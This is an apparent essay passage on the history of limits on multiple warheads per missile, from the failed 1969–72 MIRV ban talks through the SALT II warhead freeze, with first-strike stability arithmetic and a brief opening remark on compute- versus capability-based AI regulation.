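# Limits on warheads per missile, from SALT II to START II, and what they suggest for limits on AI capabilities

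## Why several warheads on one missile were thought dangerous

The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly limited how many long-range weapons each side could have. Two of them also limited a property of the weapon, the number of separately aimed warheads on one missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, set a ceiling on warheads for each type of missile. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Both rules rested on the claim that a missile with many warheads gives an advantage to the side that fires first. Proposals to regulate artificial intelligence involve a comparable choice between rules based on how much computation goes into training a system and rules based on what the system can do.

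### The missiles and what they carry

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. Crews usually launch it from a silo, a hardened shaft in the ground. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and long-range bombers can also deliver nuclear weapons at that distance, and American planners call the three together the triad.

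*Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser 1986) divides the flight of an ICBM into three phases. The engines burn for three to five minutes, the missile coasts for about 25 minutes, and the warheads then fall back through the atmosphere onto their targets. Each warhead descends inside a reentry vehicle, a cone whose coating carries heat away as it flakes off. The treaties count reentry vehicles, though "warhead" usually covers both the cone and the bomb inside it.

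Throw-weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its targets: the warheads, the mechanism that dispenses them, and any decoys. A designer can use this weight for one large warhead or divide it among several smaller ones. If each smaller warhead can go to its own target, the missile carries multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), and specialists call the missile "MIRVed".

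A small manoeuvring stage called the bus releases the warheads. After the main engines burn out, the bus uses its own guidance system and thrusters to put itself on a path to the first target. It releases one reentry vehicle, shifts to a slightly different path, releases the next, and continues until it is empty. Its fuel limits how far apart the targets can be, generally to a few hundred kilometres. Some earlier missiles scattered a cluster of warheads around a single aim point, but these were not MIRVs because the warheads could not be aimed separately.

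The United States flight-tested the first MIRVed ICBM, the three-warhead Minuteman III, in 1968 and began deploying it in 1970. The Soviet Union followed within a few years, and its heaviest missile, the SS-18, eventually carried ten warheads. By 1983 the Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 ICBM launchers with over 5,000 warheads, while the United States had 1,047 launchers with about 2,150 warheads. These figures come from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel led by Brent Scowcroft that President Reagan had asked to examine the future of American ICBMs. The Commission estimated that the Soviet ICBM force had about four times the throw-weight of the American force.

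Missiles were loaded so heavily partly to save money, since a few large missiles need fewer expensive guidance systems than many small ones carrying the same number of warheads. The Commission also blamed earlier arms control. Negotiators had limited launchers, largely because satellites can count them, and this gave governments an incentive to put more warheads on each one.

### A limit on numbers and a limit on a property

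Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It can fail even without MIRVs. In the 1950s the United States kept its bombers at a handful of bases, and Glasser cites a 1954 study by Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, which showed that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy 85 percent of the bombers. The danger came from concentrating so much retaliatory power in a few places that an attacker could find and reach. Officials also use the broader phrase "strategic stability", often loosely. The US Nuclear Posture Review Report of 2010 never defines "stable", "stability" or "instability", though the Carnegie Endowment (2013) counted 49 uses of these words in its main text.

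Arms control can limit how many missiles or warheads a country has, or it can limit a property of each missile, whatever the total. These two kinds of limit can conflict. In a RAND study, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that the types of weapon and the way each side bases them affect stability more than overall numbers do, and that cuts alone might even make a first strike more attractive. The Scowcroft Commission had reached a similar view five years earlier. In its chapter on arms control (excerpts reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2024), the Commission ranked moving towards less vulnerable deployments above cutting warheads quickly, warning that fast cuts could leave so few launchers that their survival came into doubt. Yet in the same chapter it preferred simple overall limits to detailed rules on the make-up of each force,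 because nobody could foresee where detailed rules would lead.

Four treaty terms recur in this history. Signature is a government's acceptance of a treaty's text. Ratification is a state's later, more formal consent to be bound, which in the United States requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Entry into force is when the obligations become binding, usually when the parties exchange their ratification documents. National technical means are the satellites, radars and listening posts a state uses to check compliance from outside the other state's territory.

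### What one missile can destroy

Suppose an attacker aims k warheads at each enemy silo, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying it. The silo survives only if all k of them fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k so long as the shots are independent of one another. A missile with m warheads can cover m/k silos. On average, then:

missiles destroyed per missile fired = (m/k) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

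Glasser wrote that planners generally think it prudent to assign at least two warheads to each target, however good the missile. The value of p, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo, depends mainly on accuracy. Accuracy is measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads land. If L is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, the formula Glasser used is equivalent to p = 1 − 0.5^((L/CEP)²). A value of 0.8 requires an L about one and a half times the CEP. L grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so halving the CEP raises p as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. Greater accuracy therefore made it possible for small warheads to threaten silos. Each of the three warheads on the first Minuteman III had about a seventh of the power of the single warhead on the previous missile,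 so it needed roughly half the CEP to have the same chance of destroying a silo.

Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, with k = 2 and p = 0.8. Two warheads destroy a silo with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 can target 50 silos and destroys 48 on average. The attacker then has no missiles left, while the other side has 52. If every missile has ten warheads, the attacker can target all 100 silos with 20 missiles and destroys 96 on average. It keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, while the other side has four missiles with 40. Both sides can make this calculation. With these values, each missile fired destroys more than one enemy missile on average if it carries at least three warheads, the load of a Minuteman III.

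The formula does not include the size of the two forces. If both sides cut from 100 ten-warhead missiles to 50, the attacker fires ten missiles, destroys 48 of the other side's and keeps 40, so a treaty that halved both arsenals would leave the exchange just as lopsided.

What if only one side changes its missiles? The table works through the cases.

| Attacker's force | Defender's force | Missiles fired | Warheads fired | Missiles destroyed | Warheads destroyed | Attacker's warheads left | Defender's warheads left |
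|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles, 1 warhead each | 100 missiles, 1 each | 100 | 100 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| 100 missiles, 10 each | 100 missiles, 10 each | 20 | 200 | 96 | 960 | 800 | 40 |
| 100 missiles, 10 each | 100 missiles, 1 each | 20 | 200 | 96 | 96 | 800 | 4 |
| 100 missiles, 1 each | 100 missiles, 10 each | 100 | 100 | 48 | 480 | 0 | 520 |
| 100 missiles, 10 each | 1,000 missiles, 1 each | 100 | 1,000 | 480 | 480 | 0 | 520 |

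If only the defender switches to single-warhead missiles, the attacker still needs just 20 missiles to destroy 96, because each of its own missiles still carries ten warheads. But the 200 warheads it fires now destroy only 96 warheads instead of 960, an average of 0.48 per warhead fired instead of 4.8. These averages are the same however many warheads each attacking missile carries. Putting several warheads on a missile therefore makes it a better target as well as a better weapon, even if the attacker has only single-warhead missiles.

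The same rows show that a defender that takes nine warheads off each missile and changes nothing else ends up with four surviving warheads instead of 40. Single warheads help the defender much more if it spreads the same total over many more missiles, as in the last row, where the attacker uses up its entire force and still faces 520 warheads. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces recommended moving in that direction with a new single-warhead missile of about fifteen tons. The MX, the ten-warhead missile that the United States was then developing, weighed nearly 100. A single-warhead missile on a suitable base, the Commission wrote, "inherently denies an attacker the opportunity to destroy more than one warhead" with one of its own. The Commission also recommended deploying the MX in existing silos in the meantime, to match the Soviet force and give Moscow a reason to bargain. Henry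 Kissinger, one of its senior counselors, went further that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010) quotes him as seeing no adequate solution except to try to eliminate multiple warheads.

### From a good ratio to a first strike

A favourable exchange ratio alone does not give anyone a reason to start a nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the missing step in the argument with a story that Glasser quotes. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks *he* is about to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first. Mutual suspicion can magnify even a modest advantage from surprise in this way.

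According to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, striking first makes sense only if q × C > D (his letters are changed here), where q is the probability that the opponent will strike first, C is the damage from that strike, and D is the damage from the opponent's retaliation if one strikes first oneself. In one of Glasser's invented examples, the United States loses 100 million people if it strikes second and 50 million if it strikes first. A president who cared only about those two figures would have to believe a Soviet attack was more than 50% likely before pre-emption made sense. Destroying more of the opponent's missiles on the ground lowers D, so an attack need not seem as likely before a leader might strike first.

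General John Shalikashvili, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made this case to the Senate on 1 March 1995, in support of START II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995), which recommended ratification, quotes him at length. When MIRVed ICBMs were a significant part of both forces, he said, "there was much greater incentive to shoot first during a crisis." Land-based missiles were vulnerable and each one lost took several warheads with it, so each side had reason to launch them before an enemy strike could arrive. Once all ICBMs had single warheads, he said, Russia would have to use so large a share of its warheads to destroy the American ones that it would end up worse off. The report's force estimates support this. Attacking 500 American silos with two warheads each would take 1,000 warheads, and the Congressional Research Service expected Russia to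 have only 805 on all its ICBMs under the treaty.

Missiles on submarines carry MIRVs too, and START II would have allowed them to go on doing so. The reason is clear from the survival rates that the committee used for a first strike:

| Where the warheads are | Share that survives |
|---|---|
| ICBMs in silos | about 10 percent |
| Mobile ICBMs in garrison | about 10 percent |
| Mobile ICBMs dispersed in the field | about 80 to 100 percent |
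| Trident submarine missiles, normal US practice | about 65 percent |
| Bombers on day-to-day alert | about 30 percent |

The committee called these rates "commonly accepted" but gave no source, so they are best taken as working assumptions of the time. It applied them to the force that the United States planned under START II and found that 50 of 500 ICBM warheads would survive, along with 1,092 of 1,680 on submarines and 378 of 1,260 on bombers. That makes 1,520 warheads, or 44 percent of the force, with more than 70 percent of the survivors on submarines. For the force before the START treaties, the committee put the surviving share at just over 37 percent, although far more warheads would have survived, roughly 4,100 if one applies the same rates to the 1994 totals.

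A submarine missile at sea is a poor target, even with ten warheads, because an attacker cannot find it. The Commission expected this to remain true for a long time, but it worried about concentrating warheads on a few very large submarines, each carrying some 200, and asked for research on smaller ones. It also expected submarine missiles to be accurate enough in the 1990s to threaten hardened targets, as land-based missiles already could. The case for singling out land-based missiles therefore rested increasingly on how attractive they were as targets.

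The argument also suited the United States better than Russia. At the end of 1994, Russia had 58 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and the United States had 23 percent, by the estimates in the committee's report. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control at the end of the Cold War, argues more broadly that Washington and Moscow never shared one idea of strategic stability, and that each used its own version to advance its own agenda. The arithmetic can still be right, but these interests are a reason to examine its assumptions closely.

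### How sure could an attacker be?

The formula treats each shot as independent, but real warheads share errors. If the planners have misjudged the pull of gravity along the flight path, every warhead on that path misses in the same direction, and the second one aimed at a silo fails for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, the second warhead adds nothing, and the 20 missiles in the example destroy 80 silos instead of the 96 given by the formula. Warheads can also disable one another, which specialists call fratricide. To avoid it, an attacker would have to time explosions to within a fraction of a second across missile fields in the north, middle and south of the United States.

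Glasser collected reasons to doubt the value of p itself. Neither country had fired an ICBM over the North Pole, the route an attack would take. American crews tested their missiles at special sites under controlled conditions, and the three attempts to fire a Minuteman from an operational silo had all failed, one because a speck of dust drifted into a firing circuit. A given guidance configuration had perhaps six to twelve test flights. No silo had been exposed to a nuclear explosion, and severe weather could reduce accuracy by a quarter or more.

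Moderate errors of this kind leave the attacker with an advantage but take away the confidence it would need to act on it. If the CEP is 50 percent larger than the planners believed, p falls from 0.8 to about 0.51, and a pair of warheads destroys a silo about 76 percent of the time. A ten-warhead missile then destroys 3.8 missiles instead of 4.8. The ratio still strongly favours the attacker, but 24 surviving missiles with 240 warheads are much worse for it than four with 40.

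The errors in the American estimates seem to have been larger than that. In 1983 the Commission thought that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBMs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, other Western strategists thought the SS-18s alone could destroy 65 to 80 percent. People called this threat the "window of vulnerability". Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked it against Soviet archives and found that US analysts had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which could not have carried out a successful first strike. Podvig's later essay *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, puts the share of Minuteman silos at risk at no more than about 20 percent throughout the 1970s and at most somewhat over half in the 1980s. If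 the 20 percent is read as the chance that a pair of warheads destroys a silo, a ten-warhead missile fired at five silos would destroy one missile on average, and the advantage of firing first disappears.

The United States itself acquired the accuracy that its analysts had attributed to Soviet missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the MX in 1986 and the eight-warhead Trident II submarine missile in 1990 put Soviet silos at real risk, while Soviet ICBMs still lacked that accuracy in 1991. By the end of the Cold War, the pressure to use missiles or lose them would therefore have fallen mainly on Soviet leaders.

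### Empty silos, moving missiles and submarines

The worked example also assumes that the defender waits for the attack to land before firing back. But an ICBM takes about half an hour to arrive and early-warning systems can detect its launch, so a government could fire its missiles on warning, and the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. The Commission argued that the United States could also wait for proof of an attack, because its bombers and ICBMs could not both be caught on the ground. If Soviet submarines and ICBMs launched at the same moment, the submarine warheads would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBM warheads reached the silos. A president could fire the ICBMs in that interval, after nuclear explosions on American soil had confirmed the attack.

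These options weaken the case for striking first, but launch on warning leaves a leader only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. It is also a fairly odd source of reassurance, because the vulnerability of MIRVed missiles in silos is a large part of why a government wants the option.

Mobile missiles avoid that choice. An attacker cannot aim at a truck it cannot find, which is why the committee's survival rate is so high for missiles in the field. Putting several warheads on these missiles therefore does much less harm to stability. But the trucks have to be sent out in time, because missiles in garrison survive no better than those in silos. Glasser described how each side in a crisis might disperse bombers and raise alert levels in response to the other, with each step making war look more likely. Sending out the mobile missiles could easily have the same effect.

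Submarines pose a harder problem for the argument, because they keep D high in Snyder's condition whatever happens to the silos. Warner Schilling, another strategist whom Glasser quotes, complained that the public debate about silos never addressed what the Soviet Union stood to gain from a first strike. He doubted that a leader would be swayed by reducing Soviet deaths from, say, 45 percent of the population to 40. To meet Snyder's condition with those figures, a Soviet leader would have had to be about 89 percent certain that the Americans were going to strike anyway.

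Some strategists disagreed. William Van Cleave imagined a Soviet attack limited to American military forces. Moscow would hold back enough missiles to threaten American cities, and the president would have to choose between giving way and starting the destruction of cities on both sides. Glasser replied that he could not see why a numerical advantage after a limited exchange should matter if it had no effect on how a total war would end. He thought a president might lose his nerve, but not because the other side had more weapons. He also disagreed with those who counted only each country's own dead, because a government certain of war might also strike to avoid faring far worse than its enemy.

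People who modelled the whole strategic balance disagreed about how unstable it was. Glasser calculated that crisis instability would grow between 1985 and 1990, but strongly cautioned that the result was uncertain. Kent and colleagues, writing in 1988, saw no undue degree of first-strike instability in the forces of the time. Neither result supports the claim that MIRVed ICBMs had brought the two countries close to a first strike. The worked example looks far more alarming than either because it includes only silos.

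### Multiple warheads for retaliation

In the 2021 essay on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig argues that the pressure to use missiles or lose them exists only if a country plans to limit damage to itself by destroying the other side's weapons. American planners planned that way and assumed that Soviet planners did too, but Podvig knows of no evidence that the Soviet Union ever contemplated an attack on American silos.

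His account centers on a dispute inside the Soviet government in the late 1960s, known as the "small civil war". The military wanted to keep large numbers of cheap missiles in soft silos, with a pre-emptive strike as an option. Their opponents, backed by the party secretary Dmitry Ustinov, wanted hardened silos and a strategy of riding out an attack before answering it. A commission under the scientist Mstislav Keldysh recommended the second approach, and the Defense Council adopted it in July 1969, before the Soviet MIRVed missiles existed. Multiple warheads suit that strategy because, if only a handful of some 200 heavy missiles will survive, it is much better for each to carry ten warheads than one. In the worked example, too, four surviving missiles with ten warheads each can do ten times the damage of four with one.

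In the early 1980s, as missiles grew more accurate, the Soviet Union added the option of launching while under attack. Warning systems could trigger a preliminary command, but the order to fire would follow only after sensors detected nuclear explosions. An attacker cannot hit every silo at the same instant, so some missiles would have a few minutes to launch. Missiles in silos suit this option better than missiles on trucks because orders reach them almost at once. Podvig concludes that a country that plans on losing most of its missiles is under no pressure to fire them first, and that MIRVed missiles in silos can improve crisis stability. He adds that this is not a reason to deploy more of them, and that the American force is more dangerous because of the strategy behind it.

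The history is persuasive about Soviet intentions, and together with the evidence on accuracy it refutes the strongest American claims about the SS-18. It is a weaker answer to Shalikashvili's point about targets. Even if a force is meant for retaliation, an opponent who plans to limit damage could destroy several of its warheads with each one it uses, and by Podvig's own account the United States was such an opponent. American planners also could not have verified the Soviet strategy at the time. Satellites and inspectors can help establish how many warheads a missile carries, but a ten-warhead missile built for retaliation looks much the same from outside as one built for attack.

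## The failed attempt to stop MIRVs before deployment, 1969 to 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union first had a chance to limit MIRVs before either country had put any into silos. They opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. When the talks began, the United States was flight-testing its MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not yet started testing any.

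The talks could have begun earlier. President Johnson proposed them in December 1966, but Soviet leaders wanted to wait until their forces had caught up, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history based on American archives. They were ready to talk by June 1968. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August, and later that month Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, which ended plans to open the talks in September. Richard Nixon then became president and spent most of 1969 working out a new position. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, this delay was especially damaging because it gave the United States time to develop a deployable MIRV, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year.

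### Why the United States built them

The United States publicly justified MIRVs as a way to defeat Soviet missile defences. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads, and the Soviet Union began building one around Moscow in 1966. An attacker can defeat such a system by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. *Preponderance Lost* (Cornell University Press) describes the three-warhead Minuteman III as a way to overwhelm any ABM system the Soviets might field. The Moscow system had 64 launchers in 1970, so even if every interceptor hit, the 66 warheads on 22 Minuteman IIIs would have been more than it could stop without reloading.

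MIRVs also let the same number of missiles hit more targets cheaply. The United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, with 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Fitting several warheads to each missile could double or triple the number of warheads without new silos or submarines. The Soviet Union was about to match the United States in missiles, and Kieninger shows that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, also hoped MIRVs would restore some of the lost American superiority.

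Soviet missile defences were a real reason for the MIRV programme, but the programme did not depend on them. Johnson authorised it in January 1965, before the Soviet Union started building defences around Moscow, so it began as insurance against defences that might come later. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kissinger that the Pentagon could defend MIRVs in Congress more easily if the Soviets kept an ABM system around their capital. If MIRVs had been only for getting through defences, a strict limit on ABM systems would have made them unnecessary, but the United States went on deploying them after the 1972 ABM Treaty held each side to two small defensive sites.

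### What each side could check

A flight test is hard to hide because the other side can track the reentry vehicles by radar as they separate. Once a missile is in its silo, the nose cone covers the warheads, and satellite images cannot show whether it carries one or three. Potter (1977) reported a common assumption that verifying that a country had dismantled its MIRVs would require an instrument sensitive to high-energy radiation, held close to the missile.

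Ronald Spiers ran the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs. In a secret memorandum written a month before the offers of 1970, *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), he concluded that the United States could not adequately verify a ban on MIRV deployment alone, except perhaps through random inspections of the warheads on deployed missiles, which he thought Moscow would almost certainly refuse. He proposed banning flight tests as well. The test ban would cover every kind of multiple reentry vehicle, including clusters without separate aim points, as well as manoeuvrable reentry vehicles and devices for getting through defences inside the atmosphere. Each side would announce its remaining missile tests in advance and conduct them on agreed ranges.

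No government is likely to rely on a weapon it has never flown for its deterrent, so a test ban blocks a new weapon at a stage that other countries can see. But it doesn't constrain a country that has finished testing. Spiers admitted that the United States had already flown enough tests to stop and still deploy MIRVs with confidence. Under a test ban, Washington could have been fairly sure that the Soviet Union had no working MIRV, but Moscow would have had no comparable assurance about American missiles. To reassure both sides, a ban had to be agreed before either had finished testing.

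Some American officials doubted that a ban on MIRV tests would reassure even Washington. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* (1969), which are in note form, list clandestine testing as an open question, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, apparently suggested that a cheater could test on a shorter-range missile. The Pentagon also thought that Soviet tests of multiple warheads had gone too far for a ban to work. The State Department disagreed because the Soviet missiles tested so far had scattered their warheads around one target. The State Department's view has held up better, because the Soviet Union did not begin MIRV tests until the summer of 1973.

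### The offers of 1970

In the spring of 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American SALT delegation, proposed a package called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned both MIRVs and ABM systems. Two of Kissinger's staff came to support it, but Nixon forbade Smith to present it to the Soviets. In October Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold firm. Neither delegation raised MIRVs at the Helsinki session that autumn.

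Congress made it hard for Nixon to go into the next round of talks without some proposal on MIRVs. Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, had urged him in April 1969 to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests. In the spring of 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind the president. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970) shows that he had asked for four negotiating options in March, only one of which banned MIRVs.

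In Vienna in April, the two delegations put forward these terms:

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American offer would have let the United States keep manufacturing MIRVs, which it had already tested, and store them ready to install if the treaty collapsed. The Soviet Union still needed flight tests to develop its own, and the offer would have banned them. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that the United States could have legally built up "thousands and thousands" of MIRVs. The offer also required inspection, and Kissinger knew that the Soviet Union had long objected to foreign inspectors at its missile sites. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger demanded inspection, and left production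 out of the ban, to make sure that the Soviets would say no.

The Soviet offer was no easier for Washington to accept. It would have stopped the United States from deploying its MIRVs just as they became ready, while Soviet engineers used the time to catch up. Without inspectors, the United States could not have checked Soviet factories or looked under the nose cones of Soviet missiles. Once the Soviet tests were complete, Washington would have had to rely almost entirely on trust that the Soviet Union was not deploying MIRVs.

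At the plenary meeting of 27 April, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, argued for the production ban on strategic grounds. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* records that he rejected the idea that multiple warheads would make deterrence more effective. He said that people who believed this reasoned as if missiles in fixed silos were the only weapons. They ignored submarines and bombers, and the possibility that, with early warning, the silos might be empty by the time an attack arrived. This is an odd argument for a ban, because the same facts that make MIRVs look less useful also make them look less dangerous.

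A complete ban on testing, production and deployment would have removed the most obvious unfairness in each side's proposal. Smith cabled Washington on 20 May to ask for more freedom to explore changes to the American position, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. The delegation member interviewed by WGBH said his colleagues had asked only to add production to the proposed American ban, keeping the demand for inspection, and that the White House refused.

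John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, objected in a June letter to Nixon that the inspection demand exposed the United States to the charge of having made an unreasonable proposal. His committee, the State Department and Kissinger's scientific advisers all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspections. According to *Meeting with the GAC*, Pickering's report to the secretary of state, the committee urged one more attempt in December. It proposed adding a flight-test ban to the production and deployment ban that the Soviets had offered again in November.

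By then it was largely too late to stop MIRVs. The United States finished testing them in the summer of 1970 and put the first Minuteman IIIs into silos the same year. The Interim Agreement of May 1972, the half of SALT I that dealt with offensive weapons, froze missile launchers at 2,348 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. But according to a Defense Department history, it limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the official briefing notes for that month, blamed Moscow for the lack of MIRV limits. It said the United States had tried to ban testing and deployment because these were the easiest activities to verify, and that the Soviets had in effect rejected limits through the terms of their counterproposal. The notes omitted that the American offer allowed production. They also overstated how easy it was to verify deployment, which Spiers had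 thought nobody could do from outside.

### Was a ban within reach?

The best evidence that a MIRV test ban was achievable comes from the WGBH interview. The delegation member said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a ban, even though it would have left the United States with a tested MIRV and the Soviet Union without one. They thought the effects of a ban would have justified that sacrifice. The Soviets wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, and they quickly accepted an American proposal to restrict ABM systems to the two capitals. With defences that small, a country without MIRVs could still have retaliated, which makes the sacrifice easier to understand.

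But these officials were guessing what their leaders would have done, and the man reporting their views had wanted the ban himself. The Soviet delegation never proposed to stop testing. When it renewed its offer in November, after the American tests were complete, the terms still left Soviet engineers free to catch up. Smith's 1969 package would have been even harder for Moscow to accept, because it would also have halted the Soviet missile buildup. Kieninger is highly critical of Nixon and Kissinger but concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed to the package.

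There is much less doubt about Washington's position. The president had said privately that he wanted to keep MIRVs, and the Joint Chiefs opposed even a moratorium on tests, which in their view meant trusting "an unpredictable adversary". Kissinger later maintained that the Soviets were not ready to agree to a ban. The delegation member replied that Kissinger had not been sure enough of this to let anyone ask them. This reply is persuasive, because if Kissinger had been certain of a refusal, he could have offered a complete ban at little risk, and the refusal would have helped him with the Senate. He may sincerely have thought that a ban without inspectors was too risky, but the delegation's request kept the inspectors, so it should not have troubled him.

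The American government did not want a ban on MIRVs, but it is not established that the Soviet government opposed one too. Moscow showed no willingness to stop testing, but it never had to respond to an offer that treated the two sides alike. The best chance for a ban was probably in the spring of 1969, when Brooke proposed his moratorium and the United States had flown no more than seven tests. A year later, any agreement would have required Moscow to accept a permanent disadvantage in return for an American promise it could not check.

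### More warheads on the same missiles

American files contain good forecasts of what would follow. Spiers wrote in March 1970 that the United States planned to have over 7,000 reentry vehicles by 1976. Without limits, he expected the Soviet Union to have up to 3,600 by 1975 and up to 4,600 by the end of the decade, of which 3,300 would be able to destroy hardened targets such as silos. The Americans would lead at first, but the Soviet SS-9 missile had seven times the payload of a Minuteman, and the Soviets could eventually use that capacity.

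At the time of the 1972 agreement, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig put the count at about 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles two years later and added roughly 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Spiers's forecast was, if anything, too low, because the Scowcroft Commission's count for 1983 was higher for Soviet ICBMs alone. Both countries added warheads while the freeze on launchers held. The Soviet Union carried its ICBM warheads on somewhat fewer launchers than it had in 1972, and the United States had roughly doubled its ICBM warheads on almost the same number of missiles.

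The United States tried to restrict MIRVs once it stood to lose from the lack of limits. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1973) gave Nixon options including a freeze that would keep MIRVs off Soviet ICBMs while the Americans kept theirs. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, flatly rejected a freeze of this kind in May 1973. That August, Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, the two governments settled for an equal ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each.

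A few days later, on 3 December, Kissinger told reporters of his decisions in 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. A later article on the same site, Arms Control Wonk (2016), calls such laments "lacking in candor", and the archives support that judgment by showing that other people had thought the implications through for him. In June 1969 a member of his staff sent him a calculation that 400 SS-9s could carry 3,200 accurate warheads against the Minuteman silos, which made a MIRV ban "look good". A year later McCloy warned Nixon that if the two sides left MIRVs out of the main bargain, they would probably not be able to negotiate a ban afterwards.

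## SALT II: a ceiling on warheads for each type of missile

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a treaty that would replace the 1972 freeze and last through 1985. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the outline allowed each side a total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs, and neither side could build new ICBM silos.

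The outline did not limit how many warheads each of the 1,320 missiles could carry. The ceiling would allow 3,960 warheads if every missile carried three, like the Minuteman III, and 13,200 if every missile carried ten, like the SS-18. Fitting twelve or fifteen warheads to a missile would not have broken any rule either.

This gap worried Americans because Soviet missiles were larger. *Vladivostok and Beyond* (1975), an article in an American law journal, described the American lead in warheads as offsetting the Soviet lead in throw-weight, and warned that Soviet MIRVs would eliminate the American lead. General Edward Rowny represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks and opposed the finished treaty. He later said in *Edward L. Rowny*, a volume of recollections, that the number of Soviet warheads had not seemed important while American missiles were more accurate, but he thought it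 became very important once the Soviets caught up. Podvig's work in Soviet archives suggests that they had not caught up, but American officials negotiated on the assumption that they had or soon would.

### How the freeze came about

For a year after Vladivostok the negotiators did not try to limit the number of warheads on each missile. The two delegations kept a joint draft of the treaty, with disputed words in brackets. The version of 13 November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, repeats the ceiling of 1,320 in its article on MIRVs. Its article on ICBMs covers building, moving and enlarging silos, and includes an American proposal to ban any missile larger than the largest already in service. Neither article includes a proposal from either side to limit warheads per missile.

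The delegations were arguing instead about which launchers to count. The Americans wanted to treat a missile as MIRVed if its type had ever flown with MIRVs, because satellites could not show what was under the nose cone. They also wanted to count any silo able to hold a MIRVed missile if either side had begun building it after July 1970 or rebuilt it after July 1973. The Soviet delegation rejected these proposals on instructions from Moscow.

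Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. In March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a more ambitious proposal to Moscow, with large reductions and new limits on the quality of weapons. The Soviets rejected it as inconsistent with Vladivostok. They also rejected a simpler American alternative, which would have kept the Vladivostok numbers and postponed the hardest disputes. In May the two governments agreed to build on the Vladivostok numbers and negotiate further restrictions.

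The limit on warheads grew out of one of those restrictions, which concerned new types of missile. If a treaty bans new missiles but lets each side modernise its old ones, a government can get much of the benefit of a new missile by putting more warheads on an old one. A Soviet proposal in May 1978 included a rule to prevent this, under which modernising an existing type could not increase its number of reentry vehicles.

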